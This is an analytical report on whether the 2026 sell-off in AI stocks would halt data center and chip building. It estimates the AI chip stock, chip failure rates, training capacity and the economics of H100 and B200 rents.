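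The 18% yield also overstates what CoreWeave pays to build for a customer that has already signed. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reports that the company will not sell more unsecured bonds for the time being and plans to borrow against customer contracts instead. Its banks began selling one such loan, backed by a contract with Meta, on November 30. Waters puts the loan at $4.5 billion and points out that the banks are relying on Meta's credit. A neocloud in CoreWeave's position can therefore keep building for Meta even though it can no longer afford to build capacity before it has a tenant.

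Net interest still took 23% of CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue, or $846 million of $3.66 billion. According to Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026), the company expects to pay $1.05–1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter, which would again be about 23% of revenue if revenue grows as the company forecasts.

### Loans and share sales that stalled

Failed financings are stronger evidence of a halt in building than high yields are, because a company that cannot borrow has to stop buying. Waters reports that Stanley Lee said on a Bloomberg podcast that lenders who advanced 80% of a chip's value in the summer now want to lend only 50–60%. A neocloud with $20 million of its own could buy $100 million of chips on the summer's terms but only $40–50 million on the new ones, even if it has as many customers as before.

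Other deals were slow. Nvidia and several large investment firms had announced a $500 billion financing platform, but it had not closed any loans by November 13, according to a New York Times report that Waters cites. OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion and had about $15 billion by November 12. Neither counts as a failure yet, because a new lending program may need months to agree on terms and $15 billion is still a very large sum.

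The reason a deal stops also matters. Banks paused a large loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center days after the United States began requiring export licenses for advanced chips shipped there. A bank would hesitate to finance chips that might never arrive, even if many customers were waiting for them.

Meanwhile, stronger companies could still raise money, which had become scarce mainly for companies without large profits or a creditworthy tenant. Anthropic completed its share sale, and on December 1 Amazon said it was seeking $13 billion through convertible notes, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares. The same day, shares of Hut 8, a data center company, rose 15.2% after it signed a $7.2 billion lease with a frontier AI developer.

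### Data centers that never got built

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) estimated that developers halted about $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter of 2026. The quarter ended on September 30, six days before the Nasdaq's peak, so the sell-off cannot have caused these cancellations. The sum is hard to compare with the $210 billion that the four largest hyperscalers spent in the same quarter, because a canceled project's announced price covers several years of spending, some of which might never have happened.

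Counts of stopped projects differ widely. The Yeshiva World's *AI BUILDOUT STUMBLES* (2026) reports that at least 47 major American projects were delayed or canceled during 2026. BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled* cites a count of at least 120 in the first half of the year from Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. The larger count includes any project that was obstructed or postponed, and many of those may still go ahead.

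Local opposition stopped some projects that developers wanted to build. In Menomonie, a Wisconsin city of about 17,000 people, residents protested against a $1.6 billion data center over noise, the power grid and private wells. UA.News' *Menomonie, US, suspends $1.6 billion data center project* reports that the mayor told the developer the project did not suit the city. The council then wrote new zoning rules that would require the developer to reapply. Nothing in this case suggests weak demand for computing, and the same is true when a site waits years because the local utility cannot supply enough power.

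A developer can also cite opposition to save face when it drops a project it can no longer afford. If the developer then applies for another site, or someone else takes over the land, demand is probably still there.

Microsoft's dealings with Nscale, a British neocloud, are harder to judge. Microsoft passed up an option to more than double the capacity it was renting from Nscale in Texas. The Insider's *FT* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, values the lost deal at tens of billions of dollars. Earlier in the year, Microsoft had also dropped a $3 billion deal for capacity at an Nscale site in England. But Microsoft was expanding its own data centers at the same time, so these decisions are less of a warning than they would be if it were cutting back overall. Nscale was also talking to several other possible tenants. If one of them signs, the world loses no compute, but if nobody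 does, the Texas site will be much better evidence of a halt than Menomonie.

### Spending plans for 2027

The hyperscalers' spending plans are the best public evidence about future building, because these companies order so much of the hardware. Fitzgerald's tally of what the four largest have told investors shows their combined plans rising from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then falling slightly to $720–740 billion in October. The total mixes two periods, because Microsoft's figure covers the fiscal year to June 2027.

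None of them had published a firm figure for calendar 2027 by the end of October, though Amazon and Alphabet had promised increases. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) puts Alphabet's 2027 spending at more than $300 billion, but in the quoted remarks the finance chief promised only a large increase, with details to follow at the next quarterly results.

The companies made these forecasts before the worst weeks of the sell-off. Alphabet later announced a $17 billion data center campus in Georgia, on December 2. Its shares fell 2.8% that day, according to finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). One campus doesn't represent Alphabet's whole budget, but the announcement shows that the company was still starting large projects after its share price had fallen.

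Spending figures can mislead in both directions because they depend on the timing of work as well as the amount being built. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter after forecasting $50 billion, and some neocloud shares fell about 5% on the news. Microsoft blamed the same late deliveries that led it to cut its plan, and expected some of the capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027. CoreWeave raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range from $35 billion to $37 billion because it expected to finish work sooner than planned. Some of that spending may move from 2027 into 2026, so lower spending in 2027 would not necessarily mean that CoreWeave was building less.

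Spending can also rise without adding any compute. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, listed higher memory and storage costs among the reasons for faster spending in early 2027. If servers become 10% more expensive, a budget that grows 10% buys the same number of them.

A slowdown in building could show up in what companies buy before it shows up in their total spending. Microsoft put about 75% of its latest quarterly spending into short-lived assets such as chips, up from about 50% a year earlier. UDN reads this as a preference for equipment that brings in revenue quickly. A company that fills its existing buildings with chips and starts fewer new buildings can report record spending until it runs out of space. One quarter at one company is not enough to show that this is happening, and late deliveries from suppliers may have distorted the split.

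In a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers thought at least one hyperscaler would announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to spend more. Fund managers do not set these budgets, but the hyperscalers increasingly need outside money. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Under Bank of America's highest estimate for 2027, the hyperscalers would be about $163 billion short, LaC News24 reports. If lenders refuse to fill a gap of that size, the market fall will affect construction too.

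### Orders for chips

Chip orders are the most direct indicator of future compute, and they stayed strong in autumn 2026. Nvidia raised its 2027 revenue outlook in November, the same week its shares plunged. Deutscher (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* that Micron, one of the largest makers of memory chips, had already sold 75% of its 2027 production. Its chief executive expected the chip shortage to get worse.

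Orders can overstate what customers will eventually buy. During a shortage, customers may order more than they need or ask several suppliers for the same thing, then cancel when supplies improve. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, claims that qualified demand through 2027 is ten times the company's available capacity, but that figure may involve such double counting. Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Says Demand Is Outstripping Capacity* reports the claim without saying how many of those customers were also talking to other neoclouds.

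Nvidia's revenue can also be hard to interpret. Waters reports that the company began offering creditworthy buyers up to a year to pay. Easier terms can bring sales forward, and Nvidia would record the revenue before it had the cash. Reuters reported on November 20 that American regulators were examining Nvidia's accounting. Both reports are reasons to check sales against the cash Nvidia collects and the chips data centers switch on, though neither shows that customers want fewer chips.

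Weakness elsewhere in the chip industry may not be a sign of weak demand from AI data centers. Ambarella, which makes chips for analyzing images, said that some customers had canceled or delayed orders because memory had become so expensive. If data centers are buying up the memory, as Micron's sales suggest, those cancellations and delays are a side effect of strong demand for AI hardware.

### Separating the causes

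Several things pushed AI shares down in the same weeks, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But CoreWeave's bonds slumped in mid-October, about three weeks before the elections and a month before Huang resigned, so neither event can have started the trouble in credit markets.

Higher interest rates are partly a separate cause. They lower the value of shares in general and raise costs for every borrower, whether or not AI sells well. But they also increase the revenue a data center needs. In the earlier calculation for 2026 purchases, raising the required return from 12% to 14% increases the revenue needed from users from $371 billion to about $397 billion a year. If rates rose high enough, companies could cut spending even if AI revenue matched their forecasts. That would still be an AI investment bust, because the expected revenue would no longer justify the cost.

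The elections mattered because they affected permits. By Freedom Bunker's count, the industry won only one of 45 local ballot measures on data centers, and newly elected governors called for moratoriums. Even so, the Dow Jones index of large American companies rose 3% the day after the vote, and the big fall came a day later. Intrator said the result would not affect CoreWeave's existing contracts because permits and construction were already far along. New restrictions would mostly affect projects that do not yet have permits, so they would reduce compute some years from now.

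Huang's departure affected Nvidia most. He resigned over an affair with a former executive of a cloud company that was under investigation for alleged breaches of export controls. Nvidia's shares closed at $173.73 the day before he resigned and dropped as low as $125 while he was away, a fall of 28%. They rose 30% on November 23, the day he returned. Demand for AI chips cannot have changed that much in a week, so a large part of Nvidia's fall by November 20 was due to his departure.

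On November 25, investors were also reacting to proposed American tariffs on imports from 14 trading partners and to rising inflation. Tariffs could make data centers more expensive to build. But export limits can reduce Nvidia's sales abroad while American companies go on building as before.

Even allowing for all this, there is good evidence that investors were worried about money. When the large companies reported results at the end of October, shares in Alphabet, which had spent more cash than it brought in, fell over 12% in a session, while shares in Microsoft, which had cash left over, barely moved. Alphabet's search business had also grown more slowly than analysts expected, which may explain part of the fall. But Oracle's shares rose almost 11% after it said it would limit outside financing, according to Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI* (2026).

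The news about OpenAI on December 4 differs from the rest because it concerns what users pay. *MÄRKTE USA/Abgaben erwartet*, a German market report, cites the Journal as saying that OpenAI had struggled to increase revenue since September, largely because its latest model, GPT-6.2, had a disappointing debut. Some of its customers may have moved to Anthropic or another developer, in which case the industry as a whole loses little. If total spending by users also stalls, OpenAI's shortfall will be the most serious evidence from the autumn.

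### What a halt in building would look like

By December 4, the sell-off had made borrowing much harder for neoclouds, but no hyperscaler had said it would cut its 2027 spending because of weak demand. The large companies should next give a full set of plans with their results, from late January. The table lists what to look for in those results and in the news before then.

| Evidence | A market fall alone | A halt in building |
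|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Fall, sometimes after good results | Also fall, so they cannot settle the question |
| Borrowing | Neoclouds pay much more, but can still borrow against contracts with strong customers | Lenders refuse even those loans, and hyperscalers give up bond sales they need |
| Stopped projects | Voters, permits or power shortages stop some, and developers look for other sites | Developers abandon sites that have permits and power, and no other tenant or buyer wants them |
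| Hyperscalers' plans | Hold steady or rise, with short delays when suppliers are late | Several companies cut their plans and give weak revenue or lack of funds as the reason |
| Actual spending | Keeps rising after allowing for higher chip and memory prices | Falls for several quarters in a row, with few new buildings started |
| Chip orders | Suppliers keep their forecasts and sell most of next year's output in advance | Customers cancel or postpone orders, and unsold chips pile up |

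## Counting the hardware that would remain and what it could train

If building halted, the world would still have the chips that companies had already bought, and some unfinished data centers would still open. The amount of hardware at any later date would be:

*Chips left = chips running today + chips that owners still switch on − chips that fail or that owners retire*

### The stock at the end of 2026

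Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Each chip's value is the number of 8-bit operations it can do per second divided by the H100's figure, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on speeds from specification sheets and leaves out memory and networking, so two fleets with the same count can do different amounts of useful work.

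Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all were running, because chips take time to install. About 16 million were in use if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months, and by late that year it said it needed only weeks, which supports the higher figure. But Nvidia may record a sale when it ships a chip to a server assembler, before any cloud company has it, so the delay between sale and use could be longer.

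If the 2.6-fold yearly growth reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips* held through December, chipmakers had sold a total of about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. About 42 million of those would have been running, assuming a three-month lag between sale and operation. Epoch AI also finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 would add about 33 million and bring the total to 53 million. Both estimates use the same sales data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

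Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. With the same margin, the total of 52 million could be anywhere from 35 to 78 million. The true range is probably narrower, because errors for different chips partly cancel out. Epoch AI also tracks large sites through satellite images and permits, and its *Methodology* estimates that these sites held 46% of the AI compute in operation on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Outsiders therefore know much less about where the chips are than about how many of them companies have bought.

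Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

These estimates use a loose definition of ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that outside investors own part of some data centers and that some chips are collateral for loans, so lenders could end up owning them.

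### Which unfinished data centers would open

An owner should finish a data center if the site's expected income, after running costs, exceeds the remaining cost of completing it, regardless of how much the owner has already spent.

Epoch AI put the capital cost of Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion when it held roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. If servers account for 60% of the cost, as they do at Alphabet, that is $21 billion for servers and $14 billion for buildings, power equipment and the rest. Suppose that the owner of a similar site expected to earn $40 billion from it in today's money, that a bust halves this to $20 billion, and that installing delivered chips costs $1 billion.

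| Stage when the bust comes | Still to pay, in billions of dollars | Does $20 billion of income justify finishing? |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 35 | No |
| Permitted | Almost 35 | No, though another company may want the site |
| Under construction, buildings half finished | 28 | No |
| Buildings finished, chips not yet bought | 21 | Only if chips get slightly cheaper |
| Chips delivered | 1 | Yes |
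| Powered | 0 | The site is already running |

A bust would probably make chips cheaper, which would help owners who have finished buildings but no chips. A 30% discount on servers would cut their remaining bill from $21 billion to about $15 billion. If a contract requires the owner to pay for its chips whether or not it takes them, finishing the project adds no cost for chips.

Some projects worth finishing would still stop because the owner could not borrow the rest of the money. A financially stronger company might then buy the site, although the sale could take months. Chips that had already been delivered could be used elsewhere, because their owner could sell them or move them to a building that already has power. In that case the half-built data center would stay empty, but the world would lose little compute.

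Epoch AI published schedules for individual large sites in June 2026. The expansions due between January 2027 and April 2028 add up to nearly 17 million H100-equivalents, about 40% of the estimated stock running at the end of 2026. More than half of that would come from four sites:

| Site | Due from January 2027 to April 2028, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 2.5 million |
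| Google's Goodnight | 1.75 million |
| OpenAI's Stargate UAE | 1.75 million |

No chips are scheduled to run at Hyperion before 2027, so a bust early that year could come before Meta had paid for most of them. If these four sites added nothing after 2026, the tracked expansions would shrink to about 7 million. Epoch AI also lists five other Stargate sites, in Lordstown, Milam, Michigan, New Mexico and Wisconsin, which would be easier to abandon because they have no chips and no scheduled capacity.

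Schedules for large sites are only a rough guide. The June schedule showed Meta's Prometheus site reaching a million H100-equivalents in October, but a later Epoch AI list puts it at 770,000. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was scheduled to have 1.1 million in July, and the same list puts it at 1.475 million.

### The railways that opened after the crash

In Britain's railway mania, building continued after share prices collapsed. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost more than half their value by 1850. Construction spending kept rising until 1847, and the network grew from about 2,400 miles at the end of 1845 to over 6,000 by the end of 1850. Companies never built about a third of the mileage Parliament had authorized.

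The way companies sold their shares helps explain the delay. Investors typically paid a small deposit and owed the rest in installments, which the company could demand as work went on. Money for construction therefore kept arriving after share prices had fallen, although many investors struggled to pay.

Binding leases and chip orders could keep AI construction going in the same way, as long as the companies that signed them stay solvent. The hyperscalers probably would stay solvent, but neoclouds and labs that depend on investors might not.

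### How long compute would keep growing

The time it takes to add compute depends on how much a company wants. Epoch AI estimated the delays in an analysis that predates the spending of 2026:

| What a company has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
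| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Some builders are much faster. xAI, now SpaceXAI, finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Still, much of the compute that arrives in a given year comes from decisions made the year before or earlier.

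Compute would keep growing after new money stopped because about 10 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2026. Suppliers would also have chips in production, and some buyers would have contracts they could not cancel. The next table starts from shipments of 10 million a quarter and keeps the three-month installation lag. It assumes that there is a building with power for every chip and that none fail.

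| What happens to shipments after 2026 | Running at end of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stop at once | 42 million | 52 million | 52 million |
| They halve every quarter | 42 million | 61 million | 62 million |
| They stay at the late-2026 rate | 42 million | 82 million | 122 million |
| The stock keeps growing 2.6 times a year | 42 million | 109 million | 284 million |

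If shipments halve every quarter, the stock still grows 45% in 2027, compared with 160% without the bust. In the third row, shipments stay flat and the stock nearly triples in two years. If spending stayed flat instead, the stock would grow even more, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

### Why a recovery would be slow

Investors would face the same delays when they wanted to build again. According to Epoch AI, the main limits on AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. If manufacturers cut capacity for either during a bust, more orders for processors would not produce more finished AI chips.

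How long the shortage lasted would depend on what the manufacturers had done. One that had kept its machines idle could probably restart them within months. One that had canceled an expansion would need new equipment, which comes largely from the Dutch company ASML and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Installing it and reaching good output would bring the total to about two years. If demand required new factories, construction alone would take about two and a half to three years, and permits could add more.

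Data center developers could build during that wait, so the delays would overlap. But Epoch AI argues that investors facing uncertain returns prefer to expand in steps and see what each one earns before paying for the next. Investors who had just lost money on AI would have more reason to do this. Each step would then include a lead time and a wait for revenue, so a return to 2026 growth rates could take much longer than construction alone.

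### How fast a frozen stock would shrink

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has some of the best published data on chip failures. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and over 54 days, faults in the chips or their high-bandwidth memory interrupted training 220 times. That is about 1.3% of the chips, or 9% a year.

This rate overstates permanent losses, because many chips work again after a restart or a repair. A long training run also strains chips more than many other uses. A permanent loss of 3% a year seems more plausible, but that is an assumption, and old chips may fail more often than Meta's new ones did.

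Owners also retire chips that still work. According to Epoch AI's data, an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, does about 32% as many operations per second as an H100 and draws up to 400 watts, compared with up to 700 for the H100. Replacing A100s with H100s in a building with a fixed power supply therefore increases its compute by about 80%. Owners retire other chips because spare parts run out or the manufacturer stops updating the software they need. They may also switch off a chip that no longer earns enough to cover its running costs.

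A bust would weaken the case for replacing chips to save power, because owners would have less money for new hardware and power would be easier to get with fewer new data centers opening. Many chips would probably stay in service longer than during a boom.

The stock is also very young. About 62% of the 52 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026 date from that year alone. Recorded sales for 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million, or 3% of the total, so scrapping every chip from before 2024 would barely reduce the stock.

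The following table shows what would happen if shipments stopped at the end of 2026 and owners switched on all 52 million. The six-year and four-year limits are assumptions, and owners might well run chips for longer in a bust.

| End of year | 3% fail each year, owners retire the rest after six years | 9% fail each year, owners retire the rest after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50 million | 46 million |
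| 2028 | 49 million | 38 million |
| 2029 | 46 million | 24 million |
| 2030 | 40 million | 0 |
| 2031 | 27 million | 0 |
| 2032 | 0 | 0 |

The projected stock shrinks slowly at first and then falls sharply, because companies bought most of the chips within a two-year period. The actual fall would be more gradual, since owners don't retire all their chips at the same age. Even with the pessimistic assumptions, the world would have more AI compute at the end of 2029 than the 16 million H100-equivalents it was running at the end of 2025.

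A complete stop in shipments is also unlikely. At the higher failure rate, the stock would lose about 4.7 million H100-equivalents to faults in the first year. About six weeks of shipments at the late-2026 rate could replace them.

### From chips to training runs

Four numbers determine how much training a group of chips can do:

*Training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training*

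An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 40% of peak speed is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster. At that rate, a million H100-equivalents would do about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). At 30% of peak speed, the total would be about 2.6 × 10²⁷. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic could roughly double the total, if the model trains well at lower precision.

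Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate as of September 2025. A million H100-equivalents could do nearly seven times as much in 100 days.

A lab with a million H100-equivalents and 100 days to spare might only be able to repeat what its competitors had already done. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use almost 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Few labs publish enough to check this.

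A lab also can't use all its chips for training. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That was about 11% of the world's running stock, and the same share of 42 million would be about 4.6 million.

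The table applies the even split to a lab of that size. Experiments take most of a lab's research compute, so the table also shows a final training run that uses an assumed one-fifth of it.

| Hardware in use for 100 days | H100-equivalents | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the lab's research compute | 0.46 million | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 3 |
| One million H100-equivalents | 1 million | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 7 |
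| All of Colossus 2 | 1.475 million | 5.0 × 10²⁷ | 10 |
| All the lab's research compute | 2.3 million | 7.9 × 10²⁷ | 16 |
| Every AI chip sold by the end of 2026 | 52 million | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | About 360 |

The lab could make its final training run five times larger without buying more chips, but only by stopping its experiments. It could also train for longer. A 300-day run does three times as much computation as a 100-day run, but by the end its methods would be almost a year old.

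Inference is the hardest part to predict. If customers doubled their use and each answer took as much compute as before, the lab in the table would have nothing left for research. More efficient models could prevent this. Epoch AI reports that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. But customers tend to move to more capable models, so the compute they need falls much more slowly than this cost.

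Newer chips can also serve more customer demand per H100-equivalent than older ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, much faster than raw compute. A lab with recent chips could therefore meet the same demand with fewer H100-equivalents and keep more for research.

### Why scattered chips do not add up to one cluster

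The 52 million in the last row could not all work together on a single training run. Epoch AI found 44% of the world's AI compute spread across 86 sites in September 2026, an average of roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents per site. A site of that size could repeat Grok 4's training in about three months but would need almost two years for a run of 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The obstacle is communication between sites. In ordinary training, each chip processes a different batch of data and calculates adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The chips must combine their adjustments before starting the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, every site would have to send about two terabytes per step, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If the calculation takes 20 seconds, the chips are idle almost 90% of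 the time.

A connection a hundred times faster would cut the wait to 1.6 seconds, so distance alone doesn't rule out joint training. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers. But Google owned those sites and the network between them. A buyer collecting chips from several bankrupt neoclouds would have to lease or build the connections.

Sites can also communicate less often. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each group of chips train on its own for hundreds of steps before combining results. In their experiments, it matched ordinary training with about 500 times less communication. The models were tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence that a frontier lab could train this way without losing quality.

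Mixed hardware makes training harder. If chips of different speeds get equal shares of the work, the fast ones sit idle until the slow ones finish. Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips also need different software, and a developer that has tuned its training for one may need months to move to another. Even chips of the same type may lack fast links to each other if their owner installed them in small groups to answer users' requests.

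Other work is much easier to split between distant sites. Separate sites can serve different users or run different experiments with little communication between them. They can also share the work of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the ones it gets right. Each attempt can run at a different site, and only the results have to reach the chips that update the model.

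Scattered compute could therefore take over a lab's inference and many of its experiments, freeing its largest site for training. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. For a developer planning a large training run, 100,000 linked chips at one site would be worth more than the same number spread over ten small ones.

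## Working out what surplus compute would cost

Leftover chips would speed up AI research only if developers could afford to use them. How low rents could fall depends on what the chips cost to run, because an owner does better to keep a chip running as long as its rent exceeds its cash operating cost, which covers electricity, space, staff and repairs. If a chip costs 60 cents an hour to run and rents for $1, an owner who paid $30,000 for it may never recover the money, but would lose another 40 cents an hour by turning it off.

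### How far rents could fall

An H100 server holds eight chips and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and losses in the power supply bring that to about 1.6 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 13 cents an hour per chip.

A company that rents data center space pays more for the space than for electricity. The property firm CBRE put the average asking rent for American data center space at about $184 per kilowatt a month at the end of 2024, or 32 cents an hour for each chip. A company that owns its building has already paid for the space. The table's allowance for staff and repairs is an assumed 5% of a $30,000 purchase price each year.

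| Cost of running one H100 for an hour | Company owns the building | Company rents the space |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.13 | $0.13 |
| Staff and repairs | $0.17 | $0.17 |
| Space | – | $0.32 |
| Total | $0.30 | $0.62 |

A company that cannot get out of its lease should also use the lower figure, because it owes the rent on the space whether or not the chips run.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the average price of completed H100 rentals on October 16. The hourly price could fall 77% from $2.74 before a company that rents its space had a reason to switch off its H100s, and 89% before a company that owns its building did. If staff and repairs cost twice as much as assumed, the price could still fall 71% and 83%, respectively.

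Prices for whole data centers also suggest that electricity is a small part of the rent. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put the labs' cost of renting compute at $10–13 billion a year per gigawatt. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity used all year costs about $0.7 billion, or 5–7% of that rent.

The table assumes customers rent the chip for every hour of the year. If they rent it only half the time, the owner must recover the cost of staff, repairs and space from half as many hours, and the break-even rent rises from $0.62 to about $1.11. An owner with few customers might therefore shut down some servers and fill the rest.

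Newer chips could also push an H100's rent below its running cost. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic and uses about 1.4 times as much electricity. Electricity for the same amount of calculation costs about 8 cents on a B200 and 13 cents on an H100. If there were enough surplus B200s to serve everyone, owners would switch off H100s first.

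Rents would fall to these levels only if customers wouldn't rent all the chips at a higher price. Suppose customers rent 1% more hours when rents fall by 1%. If a bust halved the hours they wanted at any given rent, the rent would have to halve, to $1.37, for them to rent every chip again. If customers responded only half as strongly to price, the rent would have to fall by three-quarters, to about $0.69.

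### What bankruptcy does to a chip

A neocloud can go bankrupt long before its chips stop being worth running. Suppose it pays $30,000 per chip and borrows 80% of that at 10% interest, to be repaid over five years. Loan payments come to about 72 cents per chip per hour, and running the chip in rented space costs another 62 cents, so the company needs $1.34 an hour to cover its bills. If the price of renting a chip falls to $1.10 an hour, the company still earns 48 cents more than its running costs, but that doesn't cover the 72 cents it owes the lender.

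In an American bankruptcy, a court can let the company sell the chips free of the lender's claim and pay the lender from the proceeds. A buyer who pays $8,000 in cash for a chip and wants a 12% return over three years needs to earn about $1.00 an hour, which is 38 cents above running costs. The same chip in the same building therefore now makes money at $1.10 an hour. The lender gets back a third of its $24,000, and the neocloud's shareholders probably get nothing.

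Bankruptcy removes the loan payments but doesn't change the price of electricity. A buyer has lower running costs than the previous owner only if it has cheaper power, empty space of its own or staff who can look after more machines. Companies with all three, such as hyperscalers, could afford to pay the most for the chips, so they would probably end up with some of the hardware.

A company can keep its machines running during bankruptcy. Core Scientific, an American bitcoin miner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and kept mining. It handed more than 27,000 machines to one lender to cancel a debt of $38.6 million, about $1,400 a machine, and left bankruptcy in January 2024. An AI cloud may find it harder to keep operating, because customers could leave if they doubt it will stay in business, and chips without staff to run them are useless to renters.

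Lenders may also refuse to sell at a low price, hoping that rents will recover. That would delay the transfer and could leave chips idle, particularly if nobody is paying the power bill. Supplier support could delay some bankruptcies. But *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reports that in November Nvidia cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them conditional on the neoclouds finding financing.

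### H100 rents since 2023

H100 rental prices have already fallen by more than half without a bust. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, describes a drop from $8 an hour to $2.85–3.50 by December 2025 as more than 300 providers entered the market. He puts the peak in late 2024, but he also cites an index at $3.06 in September 2024, so the $8 price more likely dates from the 2023 shortage. Amazon's cloud business cut its H100 prices by about 44% in June 2025.

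Longer contracts were cheaper. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), 2ooks' summary of research by the firm SemiAnalysis, puts one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025. Even that price was nearly three times the cost of running a chip in rented space, so owners had no reason to switch H100s off.

Most people in the industry then expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Instead, one-year contracts rose to $2.35 by March 2026, and customers had already booked all capacity due to open until August or September. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from coding tools, systems of several AI agents, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

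Rents rose unevenly in 2026. Ornn, which tracks chip rents, recorded B200s at $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 about six weeks later, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz. The rent reached $6.11 on May 30 and then fell 31% in three weeks, *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026) reports. It had climbed to $8.77 by October 20, so June's fall was not the start of a glut.

Other trackers report different prices. Silicon Data had the B200 at just under $5 in January and $5.50–5.80 in August, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Silicon Data's H100 price rose from just under $2 to almost $3 over the same months. Advertised prices are also higher than what renters pay. The median H100 listing in mid-October was $3.53, against $2.74 for completed rentals. Price changes within a single series are therefore more informative than comparisons across series.

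The most widely repeated figures for 2026 come from a post by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which used Ornn's data. Press reports have mixed up two of its measures, but Asianet Newsable reports them separately. The first is the rise in rents since January, which was 160% for the H200 (an H100 with more memory), 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The second compares rents with what they would have been if they had declined in a straight line over six years. Rents for all the chips were 9–143% higher than that.

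*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports rises since January of 143% for the H200, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100. The highest and lowest figures match the range that Asianet Newsable gives for the gap above the straight line, so all three are probably gaps above that line rather than rises since January.

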